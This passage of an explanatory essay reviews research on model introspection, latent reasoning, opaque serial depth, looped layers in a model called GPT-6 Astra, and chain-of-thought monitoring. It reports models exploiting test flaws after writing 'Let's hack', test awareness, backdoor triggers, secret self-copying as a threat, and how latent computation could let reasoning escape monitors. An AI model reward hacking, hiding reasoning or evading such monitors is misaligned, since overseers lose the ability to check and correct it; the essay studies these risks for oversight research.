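3. Put the token into requests, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with an answer that shows the concept, such as a flattering one. Training changes only the new token's row, until the token makes answers of that kind more likely than the model's usual answers.
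4. Ask the model what the token means. The researchers asked for synonyms, and also put twelve open questions to Gemma. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one description.
5. Replace the token in the request with the synonym or the description, and see whether the model behaves in the same way.

The last step is important because a model can easily make up a plausible definition. If the definition is any good, it should have much the same effect as the token. Hewitt and colleagues scored each version by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal behaviour $b$ and the behaviour in the training examples $e$:

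$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x-b}{e-b},$$

where $x$ is the behaviour they measured on 100 new questions. A score of 100 per cent means that Gemma behaved as the examples did, and a higher score means that it went further.

| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
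| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma had never been given a definition of any of these tokens, and training had not changed any of its other weights. But descriptions based on its own answers worked almost as well as the tokens. A model can therefore describe a concept it has learned only from examples, at least when the concept is simple.

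A description can score highly and still be inaccurate. The description for the wrong-answers token allowed Gemma to reply with a random string of characters, leave sentences unfinished or make spelling mistakes. Those instructions would produce bad answers, and the description scored 127 per cent. But it describes a more chaotic failure than giving a wrong answer, so a reader would get a distorted idea of what the token does.

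### The word "like" and the word "lack"

The token and its description differed most in their effect on overuse of "like". The word made up 0.3 per cent of Gemma's normal output and 9 per cent of the training examples. When the request contained the token, Gemma used "like" slightly more often than the examples did. When the request contained the description instead, "like" made up about 3 per cent of Gemma's words, closing only 32 per cent of the gap between its normal output and the examples.

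The English phrase "uses the word 'like' far too often" describes the habit completely, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why Gemma did not apply that description to its own behaviour. Even the 32 per cent may overstate how much Gemma could report. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies and put that into the summary. If so, Gemma was displaying the habit rather than reporting it.

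The synonyms Gemma gave for this token were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These are unrelated to "like", but the token's row of numbers started as a copy of the row for "single". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The synonyms may partly reflect what each token meant before training, so their low average is a poor measure of how much one word can convey.

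Strange synonyms sometimes worked. In an early experiment with a token for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as one of the token's synonyms. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65 per cent of the gap. Asked for a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The effect was larger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

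Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means something to the models that it doesn't mean to people. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, asking Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" therefore described the token's effect better than the ordinary English phrase did, but a human reader would have dismissed it. The meaning may not be wholly foreign to people, since someone given such an odd request might guess that the answer should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so other companies' models may not share this meaning.

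The model's report was a common English word, "lack", which had the right effect on another model but would have misled a person. This is a different problem from a missing word. New vocabulary would not have prevented the mistake, because a reader cannot tell from the word alone that the model is using it in an unusual sense.

All seven concepts could already be described in English, because the researchers had created the training examples by instructing another model in English, for example to flatter the user. A separate experiment tested a concept closer to the beyond-words view. The researchers trained a token to produce answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. English can name that property, but the name doesn't tell anyone how to write such an answer. The token succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when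 the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore give a model access to a skill that is hard to convey by example, but this result doesn't show whether Gemma could explain the skill to a person.

### Asking a model what is in its hidden states

A new token in the prompt gives the model a visible sign that there is something to explain. Researchers can also change the hidden states directly and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the hidden state after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected anything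 and what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Without the first condition, the model could have begun to talk about dust and worked out the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the layer and strength that worked best. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns while it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make it say "yes" more often, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

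When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", Claude once replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept was affecting Claude's words even as Claude denied noticing it. Claude has the word "ocean", so it failed to report the concept because it lacked access to it.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar conflict in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in its hidden states, and these signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document did not name the injected concepts. It apparently made the model more willing or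 able to report what it had already detected.

However, noticing a change is easier than naming it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts, so a perfect report would carry about 3.2 bits of information ($\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$). The reports carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, the latter about a third of the maximum. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald also found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

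#### Failures where vocabulary cannot be the cause

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, altered its hidden states for one of them, and asked which one. The correct answer was a single digit. They also trained a simple classifier to find the answer from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 per cent.

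The early model could write the digits 1 to 9, and its hidden state contained the information, but it could not yet use that information to produce the digit. Even the finished model got only 37.7 per cent right when the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The classifier also did better than chance on a network with random, untrained weights. An altered sentence evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model that detects it may still be unable to report on its reasoning in general.

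*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for a state with a common name. The researchers injected a pattern for pain, which changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable at the point where the model forms its answer. Without training, none of the ways they asked about it produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model could learn to name the state without error, through training that taught it when to use a word it already had.

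#### The small part of a concept that a model can report

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* helps to explain these failures. The researchers divided Claude's internal pattern for a concept into a part made of word-linked patterns and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. They then asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the word-linked part of a different item moved that item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped in the remainder at the same strength.

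The researchers had selected the word-linked patterns for their effect on what Claude says, so it is unsurprising that these patterns affect its reports. It is more interesting that the other 93 per cent had so little effect. If Claude needs a word-linked pattern to report a concept, it might be unable to report a concept that has no word. It might get round this limit of vocabulary by combining several words, as people do.

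Having a word for a concept is not enough to make the concept reportable, however. In another experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote "unacceptable", but the pattern for "adjective" was not among the most active ones. When the researchers asked what part of speech should come next, the pattern appeared and Claude answered correctly. Claude was already following the grammatical rule before the question made the rule reportable.

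A model's report can also be wrong even when its behaviour is right. Anthropic replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

### What a model says when there is nothing to name

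Lindsey also injected random patterns, which probably do not correspond to any concept. Claude Opus 4.1 detected them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much stronger than the concept patterns that worked best. When asked what the thought was about, it gave answers such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", which had no discernible connection to the pattern and which Lindsey suspects it made up.

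Of these experiments, this one comes closest to asking a model about a state that has no name. Claude could have said that it noticed something it couldn't identify, but it offered ordinary words instead. The question encouraged a guess by asking what the thought was about. The output step also always produces some token, so lacking a word doesn't stop a model from producing output. If a model did have a nameless concept, it might therefore give a fluent but wrong answer that a reader couldn't distinguish from any other mistake.

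The random patterns do not prove that this happens, because a random pattern probably has no meaning for Claude to report, even with a larger vocabulary.

### Translating hidden states into text

If a model cannot describe its own hidden states reliably, a second model might describe them better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. These oracles matched or beat earlier methods on tests of finding a model's hidden properties, and also worked on kinds of input absent from their training data.

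Oracles share a weakness with models that report on themselves: they always give an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's reply doesn't show how certain it is, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists made-up and vague answers as important problems, and warns that an oracle may simply recover the model's input text. For example, an oracle that answers "the user is asking about paint" might have found a thought in the hidden state, or just the words of the question.

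An oracle can also miss information that a hidden state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what a hidden state contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, and no evidence that English lacks a word for it.

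Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built autoencoders that describe a hidden state and then rebuild it from the description, without needing a question as input. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The descriptions pointed the researchers to a cause that the model had not mentioned. Some training examples were faulty, pairing prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

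The false details in these descriptions did not become noticeably rarer during training. Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any one statement was true.

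The researchers also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made them only slightly less useful for rebuilding the hidden states. This is evidence against a secret code in the English wording, and it suggests that what the descriptions capture does not depend on a particular human language. Shortening them to two or three sentences made them much less useful.

Even the full descriptions miss part of each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. They give the example of a model that behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger, and that may be unable to say what the trigger is even though other methods can detect it. But a trigger can be an ordinary word or phrase, so here too the model could have words for the information but be unable to access it.

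The training method makes it hard to interpret what is missing from the reconstruction. Before the main training, the describing model learned from summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model might be thinking about a piece of text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, objects that nothing in the training goal requires the descriptions to be accurate or even readable. The summaries keep the descriptions readable, but they also give the describing model familiar ideas to start from. The model might describe a new concept as the nearest familiar one, and the reconstruction would lose whatever was new about it.

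### Testing for a missing word

None of these experiments shows a model failing to report a concept because no word for it exists. Most of the failures involve concepts with common names, such as "ocean", "pain" or a digit, so a missing word does not explain them. The beyond-words view remains untested rather than refuted, because researchers have mostly injected concepts that they obtained from words.

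Researchers could test this directly by giving the model the missing word and checking whether its report improves. They could choose some concepts with short English names, such as flattery, and others that take a paragraph to describe, such as an arbitrary mixture of stylistic habits. They would extract a pattern for each concept from examples, inject it into the model, and ask the model what it notices. Both groups would have to be equally easy for the model to detect, so that any difference in its reports came from naming the concepts.

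The researchers would then add a new token for every concept, including those that already have names. In Hewitt and colleagues' method, the model can read new tokens but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also gives each new token a row in the output step. The model would need that row to use the word in a report. The training should include only ordinary text that illustrates the concept, with no injected patterns, or the model could learn the correct report by rote, as it did with pain.

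If the model began using the new tokens to report the concepts that had lacked words, and its reports of concepts that already had words improved much less, the missing words would have been the obstacle. If it could use the new tokens in conversation but still failed to report the injected patterns, the problem would be the model's access to those patterns, and a larger vocabulary would not solve it.

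## How much of a model's reasoning has to be written down

Words can help with thinking even when nobody needs to report anything, because they are a convenient way to store results. The best-known human evidence comes from the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers.

In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Peter Gordon (2004) laid out small objects such as batteries and asked Pirahã adults to lay out the same number. They did well with two or three objects and became less accurate as the number grew, making the kind of errors people make when they estimate instead of counting. Gordon thought this might be a rare case of strong linguistic determinism.

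Michael Frank and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). They asked people to match spools of thread with an equal number of balloons. Participants made almost no mistakes with up to ten spools when they could place one balloon beside each spool. They made many more when the experimenters hid the spools or dropped them one at a time into a can. They also made mistakes when they had to lay the balloons at right angles to a row of spools they could still see, so memory was not the only difficulty. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can match quantities exactly without number words, and that the words are a tool for keeping track of a quantity across time and space. English speakers rely on the same tool, and in a 2012 study by Frank's group, they estimated instead of counting when a verbal task kept them from counting silently.

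Researchers disagree about whether people need number words to match quantities exactly. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found that Pirahã speakers could not reliably match more than three objects, even when the objects were side by side. They suggested that the villagers tested in 2008 may have done better because some had had lessons in number words. But all the studies found that people without number words had trouble once the objects were out of sight.

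A language model depends on written words more than people do, because it has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token, while a person can think for an hour before saying anything.

### Why writing a result down helps

Inside a model, information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. If a result first appears at layer 60 of an 80-layer model, only the 20 layers above can use it, at this token or any later one. If the model writes the result down, the written token enters at the first layer on the next pass, so all 80 layers can use it.

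Suppose a prompt lists eight lockers, each containing a note with the number of another locker:

1→5, 2→6, 3→7, 4→3, 5→2, 6→8, 7→1, 8→4

Each locker contains a note with the number of another locker. Someone starts at locker 3 and follows four notes, going to 7, 1, 5 and finally 2, which is the answer. The second lookup can't start until the first has returned 7. If each lookup takes two layers, a model with 80 layers can follow at most 40 notes this way in one forward pass. If the model writes down each locker number as it goes, every pass needs only one lookup, and the path can be as long as the model has room to write.

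However, the model could take a shortcut by working out where two notes lead from every locker at the same time. Two notes lead from locker 3 to locker 1, and two notes lead from locker 1 to locker 2, so joining these gives the four-note answer in two rounds instead of four. A third round covers eight notes, and $k$ rounds cover $2^k$. Layers process all positions in parallel, so a model could in principle learn this method. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky (2024) proved that, for a similar task, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the chain. A model may therefore need far fewer layers for a 40-step problem than it would if it did the steps one at a time.

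### What theorists have proved

Theorists study these limits by comparing a model to a circuit, a network of simple operations. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises the results for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A shallow circuit can do the same job as a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without first writing out its reasoning. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of that circuit either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the length of the input. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits that shallow cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time, such as planning a series of decisions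 whose outcomes are partly random.

A chain of thought removes this limit. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can match any circuit of $T$ operations if it can first write roughly $T$ tokens. The same year, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the input's length (its square or cube, for instance), transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

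These theorems are about inputs that get longer and longer while the model stays the same size, so they don't show whether a particular 80-layer model can follow 40 notes. They also show that suitable weights exist, but don't show that training will find them.

The theorems also give no special role to human language. They require the written tokens to store intermediate results, which a private code could do as well as Russian, so they support the limit view only on the length of calculations. Training doesn't necessarily favour readable steps either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning treats the written steps much like hidden states, improving them only through their contribution to a good final answer.

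### Measuring the depth between readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the argument into a number that researchers can calculate for a real model. This number, which they call opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. They allow each operation at most two inputs, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds, with four sums in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

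The calculated upper limit on depth is 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Longer inputs barely raise the limit, since doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations for the smaller model.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens:

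$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big).$$

The brackets around the logarithms mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of $80 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 6{,}880$. The table shows how the depth changes if the same model can keep computing without writing anything down.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
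|---|---|
| Writes every step as text | 6,880 |
| Runs all its layers twice before each token | 13,760 |
| Feeds its hidden state back 1,000 times without writing | 6,880,000 |

The figure in the top row is the same whether the model writes ten tokens or a hundred thousand, because the count restarts with each written token. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. AI companies have made their models' calculations longer mainly by having them write more.

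All these figures depend on which steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. Its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding standard model if the drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they do not.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of Redwood Research's post, proposes that a model's tokens count if they meet three conditions. The model must have first learned them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, it must have gained no new tokens without such a meaning, and nobody can have since trained it to use the old ones as a code for some other kind of data. English descriptions from an autoencoder would fail if it had been heavily trained to pack information about hidden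 states into them, even though anyone could read them. A chain of thought still passes if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. Because the rule depends on how the model learned to use its tokens, it cannot guarantee that a reader will understand them.

### How much a token can carry

A written token also carries much less information than the hidden state behind it. The token carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state of 4,096 numbers described earlier takes up 65,536 bits of storage. Writing out that hidden state in full would take nearly 3,900 tokens.

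Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only if all tokens are equally likely, but in ordinary prose the next token is often easy to guess. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits.

The storage size of a hidden state overstates its usable content by more. Its numbers depend on one another, and small changes in their last digits make little difference to later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built autoencoders that reconstructed much of a hidden state from a few paragraphs of English, which allows a rough check. Even 300 tokens can carry at most about 5,100 bits, less than a tenth of the storage size. The reconstructions were imperfect, though, and the missing part could contain many more bits than its size suggests.

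A model also computes everything in a hidden state from its weights and the text so far. When it writes one word and discards the rest of its last hidden state, it loses the results of computation that it can often redo from the same text. Later tokens can also use the hidden states from the lower layers. The ratio of 3,900 to 1 therefore exaggerates what a model loses by having to write. The loss matters most when the discarded computation was long, or when one word has to stand for several possibilities that the model was still considering.

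### Dots in place of words

Writing before answering can help a model even if the symbols it writes are meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. When the models could produce a row of dots before answering, they solved versions of the problem that they could not solve by answering immediately.

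The dots record nothing, but each one gives the model another set of hidden states to compute with. It can check different combinations at different dots and collect the results at the end. In the locker example, a model that reads from left to right can't use later notes while processing earlier ones. Eight dots after the list would let it check every locker with the whole list available. Dots therefore let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't extend the longest chain of dependent steps it can carry out, because reading a dot back gives the model no new information.

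The models learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions that could be split into independent parts, and ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. Commercial language models of the time had shown no benefit from meaningless tokens in tests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 77.1 per cent on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. Placing the numbers from 1 to 10 after the question raised the score by 2.1 percentage points, counting to 100 raised it by 9.5, and counting to 500 raised it by 12.4. Counting to 1,000 gave no further gain.

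Extra room for computation readily explains why the gain kept growing between 10 tokens and 500. The instructions also mentioned the extra tokens, which might have led Astra to treat the question as hard, but that doesn't readily explain the continued growth. The extra tokens didn't always help. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered the score by 14.2 points.

### Feeding hidden states back

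*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Shibo Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. The model can do this several times before it returns to writing text. Its reasoning during these rounds is fully latent, because each round adds a complete pass through the layers without producing a word.

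The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test was a set of logic puzzles in which the model had to find a path through a network of invented categories, many of them dead ends. Coconut solved 97 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for a version that wrote out its steps and 76.7 per cent for one that answered immediately. On school mathematics, the version that wrote out its steps did best, with 42.9 per cent, followed by Coconut with 34.1 per cent and the version that answered immediately with 16.5 per cent.

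The puzzles suggest why a hidden state can sometimes do better than a word. The model can express every category in words, but each written step commits it to one, which may be a dead end. When Hao and colleagues examined the hidden states that Coconut fed back, they found several possible next steps represented at once, with different weights. This is some of the most direct evidence that writing in words can hold back a model's reasoning.

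Even so, Coconut learned from language. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with hidden states a few at a time. Without this gradual training, its score on school mathematics fell to about that of a model that answers immediately. Feeding hidden states back also makes training slow, because the model has to finish one step before it can start the next. In ordinary training, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process every position in parallel.

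The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, keeps the written token and adds the hidden state to it. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems with this design and was at least as accurate as without it. The solutions were no longer shorter after the model was also trained to follow instructions. The study didn't include a test of whether adding ordinary layers would have done as much.

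Sheffield and colleagues are especially worried about scaled-up versions of this design, because the hidden state could pass from token to token through an entire text. The model would still produce visible words, but information could also travel from the top of the network back to the bottom without passing through them.

### Running the same layers again

Looping layers is a more limited way to extend the computation a model does without writing it down. The hidden states pass through the same layers two or more times before the model chooses a token. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. Its developers found that a third pass brought little further improvement. Another open model, ByteDance's Ouro, runs 48 layers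 four times, for 192 layers of computation.

In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat some of its layers a different number of times each time it runs. It has two layers at the start, four that run in a loop and two at the end, so 32 loops amount to 132 layers. Extra loops stopped helping after about eight on a test of everyday common sense, but continued to help on school mathematics and programming.

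That difference makes sense if looping gives a model more computation but no more knowledge. Raschka describes another 2025 study in which looping left the amount of information a model could memorise almost unchanged but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics.

Looping is attractive to companies because it improves the performance of a model of a given size. Estimates of how much computing power it saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies with estimates of 50 to 90 per cent. Raschka reports a more careful comparison from September 2026 of looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory. The looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same quality.

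A looped model can still write a chain of thought. It does more computation before each token, as a model with more layers would. Looping becomes a serious alternative to writing the reasoning down only if the model loops a great many times.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers, in Astra. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that, if true, the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

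Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses looped layers. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

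Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who first called the report "very bad if true" and then called the figure great news. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that looping is similar to stacking more layers. She said she would worry if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 passes before each token, which a factor of two rules out.

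But a factor of two still matters. Depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that Redwood Research equates a doubling with years of normal progress. On problems with a shortcut, a doubling can also achieve more than a factor of two suggests. In the locker example, five rounds cover 32 notes and ten cover 1,024, provided the model has learned the shortcut and has enough room to use it. Outsiders know only the ratio, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth.

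Other critics worried less about Astra than about what might come next. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that competitors would take it further. A company that has built a looped model can increase the number of loops, and nothing in the design indicates where to stop.

The two sides also disagree about what looping has already done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to greater capability rather than architecture, while Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with depth being an important cause. Only OpenAI knows enough about Astra to settle this, for example by training a comparable model without the loops.

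### What models can solve without writing

A model's depth limits what it could do without writing out its reasoning. To measure what it actually does, researchers ask it to answer with no written reasoning. They often express the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its time horizon.

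*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and gives a similar but very rough estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so there were too few hard questions to locate its limit. On the 31 sets with short answers, the estimate was 2.5 hours. It fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. That assumption is reasonable for tasks lasting days, but it makes the headline figure depend partly on assumed results. Requiring success 80 per cent of the time, instead of half, reduced the horizon to about a minute and a half.

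The scores on particular tasks are more informative. The table shows some of them, all without written reasoning.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to 10 lookups | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 15% |

Astra can evidently follow ten notes from locker to locker without writing anything down. It does much worse on sudoku and KenKen, where solving one cell often depends on having solved several others. The depth argument predicts roughly this pattern. Crosswords also depend on vocabulary and spelling, however, so a low crossword score need not mean that Astra ran out of layers.

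Time horizons are a poor guide to how many steps a model takes, because a problem that takes a person half an hour may not require half an hour of steps that each depend on the last. A person has to try ideas one after another and do the arithmetic by hand, while a model can recognise a type of problem from its training and test several approaches in parallel. This would help explain how Astra's horizon in mathematics could be almost nine times its predecessor's when its depth is at most twice GPT-4's. Raschka credits most of Astra's improvement to better training and data.

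The limit view predicted that accuracy would fall sharply on long problems when a model cannot write down its steps. It does fall, and OpenAI could still find mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. But the problem length at which it falls has changed a lot from one model to the next, while the languages they write in have stayed the same. A few number words might be enough to let the Pirahã keep track of more, but a model already has the words, and what it can do without writing them down depends on its layers and training.

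## What this means for monitoring a model's written reasoning

If a model has to write down its steps on hard problems, and writes them in a language like English or Russian, people can read its reasoning before it acts. AI companies already use chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs, usually language models themselves, that read another model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The company can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it. The more a model depends on words to think, the more such a monitor can catch.

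### Necessity and habit

The best-known argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and 39 co-authors published in July 2025. It distinguishes between reasoning that a model has to write down to do a task and reasoning that it tends to write down even when it doesn't have to.

A current model can price two paint samples without writing out its reasoning, so whether a reader sees the words *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) depends on what the model tends to write down. If the order had 400 paints and each discount depended on the running total, the model would probably have to write out the sums.

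Monitoring is more reliable when a model needs its written reasoning to do the task, since it can't drop a step it needs. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. They call this the "externalized reasoning property". The first claim is based on the limited depth of a single pass through the transformer's layers. The second is based on the observation that models, which learn to write by imitating people, have so far mostly kept using words as people do.

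The argument also assumes that the worst things a model could do take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for plans such as secretly copying itself to another computer, but they call it an open question. Some harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong database with a single command, may take very little reasoning.

Reasoning that models write out of habit has been useful too. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Their reasoning also helps researchers to spot bad tests, for example by showing that a model has memorised the answers or identified the task as unrealistic. It can show awareness of being tested, which would be hard to detect from the code alone. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6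 Sol.

Nobody knows how much of this success depends on models writing out reasoning when they don't need to. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that models do this, and warns that they could stop if training rewarded them for getting past monitors. It also finds that whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, so a company can't assume that a safety argument for one model holds for the next.

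### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This makes it partly a fact about the reader, because a better monitor can get more out of the same text. The study has 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, of three types:

- **Intervention.** The experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
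- **Process.** Experts list the few ways of solving a problem, such as the theorems it requires, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The experimenters can measure some feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

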